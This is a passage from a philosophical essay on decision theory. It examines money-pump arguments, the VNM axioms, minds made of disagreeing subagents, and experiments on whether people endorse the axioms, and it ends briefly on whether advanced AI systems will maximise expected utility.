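Money pumps also require a fixed description of the outcomes. If "working after paying for nothing" counts as a different outcome from "working with $1 less", the translator can dislike the first and refuse to pay. Gustafsson limits such distinctions by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself, and after the toss she wants the winner to have the treat. Gustafsson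 says that if her preference is rational, a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. But he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about not being a money pump.

His argument therefore depends on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about. If a mother may care whether her children had a fair chance, it seems the translator may also care whether her parts did.

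Gustafsson also assumes that preferences that would force an agent into a mistake in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. But the translator may never meet anyone who makes such offers, and Bales points out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody will attempt. This makes the charge of self-defeat less pressing, though it doesn't refute Gustafsson, who is asking what is rational rather than what is useful.

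Gustafsson's arguments for the four axioms also build on each other in order. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes the other three. If Thornley and Petersen are right that an agent can safely leave options unranked, the last three arguments do not apply as they stand to a translator whose parts hold vetoes.

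For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump. Someone who will accept no risk of a disaster, however small, will pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks excessive, but she gets a little safety for her penny, whereas a true money pump would make her pay for something she could have kept for free.

Finally, he counts paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but he doesn't count every missed gain as one. Someone might be given an endless series of offers, each worth another dollar, but lose money overall if she accepts them all. If she prefers more money, she has to stop somewhere, and wherever she stops, she could have done better by stopping later. Sensible preferences can therefore force someone to miss a gain. Wentworth and Lorell's argument against vetoes was about missed gains, not about paying for what one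 could have kept. Still, a mind that could easily have had more from a few offers has a reason to change how it decides.

### Whether an incoherent mind has a reason to change

An observer sees an agent lose a dollar and get nothing for it, but the agent may see a series of trades, each of which she considered an improvement. It isn't obvious why the loss should make her reform when she could be content with the improvements.

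Some inconsistencies even seem to leave an agent with no reason to fix them. Suppose an agent is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By trading at both rates, she can get from almost any combination of apples and money to any other through trades she doesn't mind. If that makes her indifferent between all of them, she has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

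The translator's cycle gives her more guidance. Her majority prefers working for free to working with $1 less. It ranks only rest below working with $1 less, and it prefers working for free to rest as well. Gustafsson discusses a rule that rejects an option when some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. This rule gives her a reason not to end up working with $1 less, even though her preferences are cyclic, but it doesn't determine which of her three preferences she should give up.

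Her parts give her a more direct reason to reform. Each has a transitive ranking and would rather work for free than pay $1 to work, so they can agree that majority voting has failed them. An undivided agent with cyclic preferences has no parts that could agree on this, so in this respect a divided mind may have a better reason to reform.

This reason applies only when every part loses. Suppose the translator's parts take turns in control, and each pays $1 to move her between the desk and the sofa. She ends up back on the sofa with $2 less, as she would in a money pump. But if she spent an hour at the desk in between, the work part may think the hour was worth the money. If she moved back at once, neither part gained anything, and both have a reason to stop.

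### Who has to follow the axioms

Anna Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* led to a long discussion of which minds the axioms of expected utility theory apply to. One reader asked whether ants, anthills, families, companies and countries need to satisfy them. For a divided mind, the axioms could apply to each subagent, to the whole mind, or to the rule that turns the subagents' preferences into choices.

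A divided mind can violate the VNM axioms even if each of its subagents satisfies them. Together, the subagents can produce cyclic preferences when they vote, gaps in preferences when they hold vetoes, and preference reversals when their influence changes. Bales notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can make their preferences intransitive. Because companies face strong competition, he infers that either the risk of exploitation is small in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

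A mind sometimes does better as a whole if its subagents violate the axioms. Suppose two subagents each manage half of a mind's savings. They follow the same rule but cannot consult each other, and the mind wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its total wealth. Each subagent can stake part of its money on its own coin toss, which returns three times the stake or nothing. An investor with the same aim and a single coin would stake 25 per cent of their wealth. The two subagents should each stake about 46 per cent of their half, because one may win when the other loses.

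Each of them now faces a gamble that turns every dollar into either $6 or one cent, with equal probability. The table shows the expected natural logarithm of the factor by which total wealth changes.

| What the subagents do | Result for the whole |
|---|---|
| Both refuse the gamble | 0 |
| Both accept the gamble | −0.15 |
| Each tosses its own coin to decide | +0.10 |
| One accepts and the other refuses | +0.28 |

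If both subagents must follow the same rule, refusing the gamble is better than accepting it, so independence would require each to prefer refusing to a coin toss between the two. But the whole does better if each subagent tosses its own coin, which lowers the chance that both lose almost everything to 1/16, from 1/4 when both accept. The whole would do best if exactly one gambled, but the subagents would have to consult each other to arrange that. The best common rule for the subagents therefore violates independence, even though the whole has an ordinary utility function.

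Applying the axioms to the whole mind raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent who falls for a money pump may not be irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended such agents by comparing them with players in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players can be rational, perhaps the successive selves of one person can be too.

Gustafsson answers that a prisoner's dilemma requires players with different preferences. In his money pumps, the agent has the same preferences throughout, and her later selves know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. This is convincing for an undivided agent, but the translator's parts do have different preferences. When both press for the whole evening and she dithers, neither part has chosen badly. We can criticise her for not changing how her parts decide if she can step back and do so, but there may be nobody to criticise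 if she is only her parts and their struggle.

An aggregation rule is not an agent, so it cannot be irrational, but the subagents all have a reason to replace it if it repeatedly gives them outcomes that every one of them ranks below another outcome they could have had. Majority voting did this when it cost the translator $1. A coin toss between working and resting need not do this if she cannot split the evening and both parts accept the result. Her preference for the toss violates independence, but no plan open to her would be better for both parts.

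### The dispute over VNM-agents

Salamon uses "VNM-agent" to mean something that has a fixed utility function and always chooses whatever maximises its expected value. She asks whether every mind would become one if it grew intelligent enough. She suspects that there are several simple mathematical models of a mind, and that people or machines that take one as an ideal could get better at living up to it for a time. The theorem about VNM-agents would then be true but apply only approximately, like a theorem about frictionless planes.

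She lists several assumptions that she thinks we rely on when we apply the theorem to a real mind:

- The mind gains nothing by thinking in one way instead of another, and it can choose anything without losing control of itself.
- Independence holds. She doubts this for a mind made of many small agents that stay together only if it treats them fairly.
- The mind cares only about the external world, and not about how it makes decisions.
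- The mind's goals refer accurately and stably to things in the world.

The first assumption is often false for people. Salamon points out that someone who chooses to diet sometimes loses control of herself, just as a ruler who adopts unpopular policies may lose power.

Oliver Habryka replied that only the assumption about independence belongs to the axioms. He thinks the test of VNM-rationality is roughly whether others can exploit you, and that people wrongly imagine it as a particular kind of mental machinery. He does not know exactly what he values, but he would not pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then another back unless he really enjoyed taxi rides. A mind that benefits from thinking in a certain way can also pass this test, and it then has a utility function even if nobody could write it down.

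Steven Byrnes called the appeal to exploitation circular. If he cared only about the state of the world in the distant future, exploitation would leave him with less of what he wanted. But if he also cares about how he acts, he can accept being exploitable and still want to act that way. Another participant added that when Habryka says he cannot be exploited, he is already assuming some definition of consequences. If anything can count as a consequence, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function.

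Habryka is right that the axioms do not require a mind to be built in any particular way. But his exception for people who like taxis supports Byrnes, since a round trip is a loss only to someone who does not care about the ride. Before anyone can test whether the translator can be exploited, they have to decide whether "resting after a fair toss" and "resting because the work part was too weak to object" may count as different outcomes for her.

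Kulveit accepted that the risk of exploitation puts some pressure on minds to satisfy the axioms, but he thought that being made of parts, or belonging to something larger, puts stronger pressure on them. He gave no measurements. The translator whose work part has a weight of 0.7 shows how pressure from within could arise. Nobody can turn her into a money pump, but her rest part would do better if she dithered, so it has a reason to disrupt her every night.

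Salamon suggests an economy as an alternative to the VNM-agent. People who fear some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it never happens. Adding a chance of the event can therefore change what the economy pursues when the event does not occur, which violates independence. Economies nevertheless persist and become better at producing things. Salamon admits that she has no theory of how an economy protects itself from armies and thieves, but she also knows of none that explains how a VNM-agent keeps parts of its mind from acquiring new goals.

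### Consistency as part of having preferences

Another participant in the discussion argued that "rational" no longer applies once there is no persistent agent, just as "wet" does not apply to an abstract mathematical structure. This is close to the second answer to why the axioms matter. The philosopher Donald Davidson developed a similar view, comparing attributing attitudes to measuring length. We could not attribute preferences to someone whose choices had no consistent pattern, just as we could not assign lengths to objects if "longer than" were not transitive.

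But this answer gives us little to criticise. If the majority preference among the translator's parts is cyclic, she has no overall preference among the three evenings, rather than one she ought to correct. Each part's own preferences are still consistent.

Having preferences also seems to require only fairly loose consistency. The 17 students in May's experiment who chose marriage partners in a circle surely had preferences about partners. Each probably favoured whoever was better in two of the three qualities. Someone who cannot rank two careers still prefers either one to unemployment. At most, the answer shows that a mind with preferences must be consistent to some degree, not that its preferences must satisfy completeness or independence.

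### Choosing while the conflict lasts

If the axioms do not force the translator to settle her conflict before she acts, she needs another way to choose. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that expected utility theory does not help here, because incomplete preferences do not yield the single utility function it needs. They argue that the theory should change, because a norm for finite agents has to be one they can follow, and nobody can maintain a coherent ranking of infinitely many outcomes.

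Gustafsson's view of preference weakens this argument. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so an agent need not have made every comparison. But all the rankings she is disposed to make would still have to be consistent with one another, and no finite agent could check that they are.

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of rational choice for people who must act before they have resolved a conflict. He represents such a person by a set of utility functions, each of which she still considers a permissible way to evaluate her options. The set also contains the weighted averages of those functions, since she has not ruled out a compromise. If she is undecided about the facts, Levi adds a set of probability functions. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible pair of utility and probability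 functions.

Suppose the translator has not ruled out any weight w for her work part. Splitting, working and resting each come first for some values of w, so she may do any of the three, but she may not dither. Levi lets her choose among these admissible options using a secondary consideration, such as how bad each could turn out to be. Splitting is worth 3 on every weighting, while working and resting could each be worth 0, so she can split the evening on that basis without deciding how much work matters compared with rest.

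Levi's theory rules out some options that parts with vetoes would keep. Suppose interruptions made a split evening worth only 2 to each part. The rest part would veto a move to an evening of work, and the work part would veto a move to an evening of rest, because each would be worse off. But for any w, at least one of working and resting is worth 2.5 or more to the whole, so splitting is not admissible.

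Splitting would be admissible if the translator's only alternative were working, because splitting is better when w is below 0.4. It would also be admissible if her only alternative were resting, but not if she has both. No ranking of pairs of options produces this pattern, and Levi accepts that rational choice need not follow a ranking. His verdict is easy to defend if she can toss a coin between working and resting, since the toss gives each part 2.5. Without a coin, his verdict rules out splitting, the only option that both parts prefer to dithering.

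Bales and colleagues defend a more permissive principle, Competitiveness. It says that an act is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. Suppose a friend puts a plan to work all evening in one envelope and a plan to rest in another, secretly tossing a coin to decide which goes where. The friend then adds a treat to the left envelope, worth 0.2 to each part of the translator's mind. The translator does not rank working with a treat against resting, or resting with a treat against working, so the right envelope's result is no worse than the left's, however the coin landed. Competitiveness therefore permits the translator to take the right envelope and forgo the treat.

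Levi's theory requires her to take the left envelope, since it is worth 0.2 more on every weighting. So does prospectism, the philosopher Caspar Hare's theory that evaluates options by the possible completions of an agent's preferences. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with Competitiveness. But prospectism gives the better answer for a mind made of parts. Each part expects 2.7 from the left envelope and 2.5 from the right, so both want the treat.

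### When a choice changes the chooser

Savage's theory assumes that an agent's acts don't affect how likely each state of the world is. This is often false for a divided mind, because its acts change its moods. When the translator starts working, for example, her wish to rest grows.

Suppose she can start work at seven or rest first and work later. Whether she is exhausted or still fresh by nine depends partly on which she chooses.

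| | Value if exhausted by nine | Value if fresh at nine | Probability of exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work at seven | 2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Rest first | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

Starting work is better by 1 in either case, so she would start at once if she used the same probability of exhaustion for both acts. That would be a mistake, because starting at once makes exhaustion much more likely. Bales and colleagues describe the same mistake in someone who hears an air-raid siren, reasons that he will either die or survive, and stays out of the shelter because he would be more comfortable outside in either case.

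The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that avoids the problem. It treats acts, states and consequences alike, as propositions that can be true or false. The desirability of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(s given A) · V(A and s),

summed over the states s. Starting work at once has a desirability of 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 5 = 2.9, and resting first has 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 4 = 3.4, so she should rest first.

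A follower of Savage could reach the same answer by redefining the states. One state might be "she would be exhausted if she started at seven, but not if she rested first", and her choice would not affect whether this was true. But Savage's theory would still require her to have preferences over every combination of states and consequences. A commenter on Salamon's essay recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory and points out that under it, an agent only has to evaluate propositions she considers possible. This also helps with the finely described outcomes in the dispute over fairness. Garrabrant's couple could evaluate "Atlanta, after an 80 per cent chance of California came to nothing" without considering an impossible lottery that yields this outcome for certain.

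However, the formula counts what an act indicates as well as what it causes. When a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink, she raises her own estimate of the chance that she will stay sober next month. A sceptic about Ainslie's theory asked whether refusing changes her future or only reveals it. Jeffrey's formula gives her a reason to refuse in either case, whereas causal decision theory counts only what refusing causes. The commenter notes that both approaches can be stated within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, so adopting it does not decide between them.

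The theory still assumes one complete ranking and represents it as maximising expected utility. It can describe how the translator's choices change her, but it gives no way to combine the parts of her that disagree.

### Whether people endorse the axioms

The third answer, that people accept the axioms on reflection, is open to experiment. Most of the experiments concern choices like those Allais described. Savage argued for independence in such cases by presenting them as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With prizes in millions of euros, the four options are:

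| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safer option | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical, so it seems inconsistent to take the safer option first and the riskier option second. Savage admitted that he had been inclined to choose this way, and said the table changed his mind.

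Other people have been harder to persuade. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave a small group of people hypothetical choices like Allais's. They then showed each person an argument for choosing the other way and asked everyone to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern in the second round. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 participants and real incentives, and report in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* that people still violated the axiom after seeing the arguments.

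In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found support for the axioms. They first gave participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with an axiom they had selected. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them. In a 2019 working paper, the researchers reported that a majority did so and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes.

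People answer different questions under the two methods. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants considered an axiom as an abstract rule before they saw what following it would require them to give up. They may then have changed their choices just to be consistent with what they had said. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that participants could also revise their endorsement of the axiom, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Humphrey and Kruse tested only the sure-thing principle, which is among the most disputed axioms, so their result may not apply to transitivity.

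Together, the experiments suggest that many people like the axioms as general rules, but many also stand by particular choices that break one of them. If an axiom's authority comes from endorsement, it has authority only over people who endorse it, and it may lose that authority over some of them once they see what it forbids.

These participants were also choosing between lotteries, and someone who endorses independence for such choices may not be committed to following it when her own parts disagree. She could accept the argument about tickets and still reject the axiom after learning that it forbids preferring a fair coin toss to choosing who loses. Experimenters could test this by repeating Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure with choices that affect two other people, as in Machina's example of the mother.

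### Whether advanced minds will satisfy the axioms

What a mind ought to do is a separate question from what it will do. Bales examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, because violating the axioms would make them exploitable and their developers will put great effort into making them competent. He rejects each step. Nobody has found a true money pump that exploits agents who violate the continuity axiom. Satisfying all the axioms takes computation and effort that could improve a system in other ways, and it gives little protection, since people mostly take advantage of others through lies, threats or better information. Even if a system did maximise expected utility, knowing this would not help us predict its behaviour unless we also knew something about its goals, because a suitable utility function can fit any behaviour. Bales does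 think it plausible that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others are likely to exploit them.
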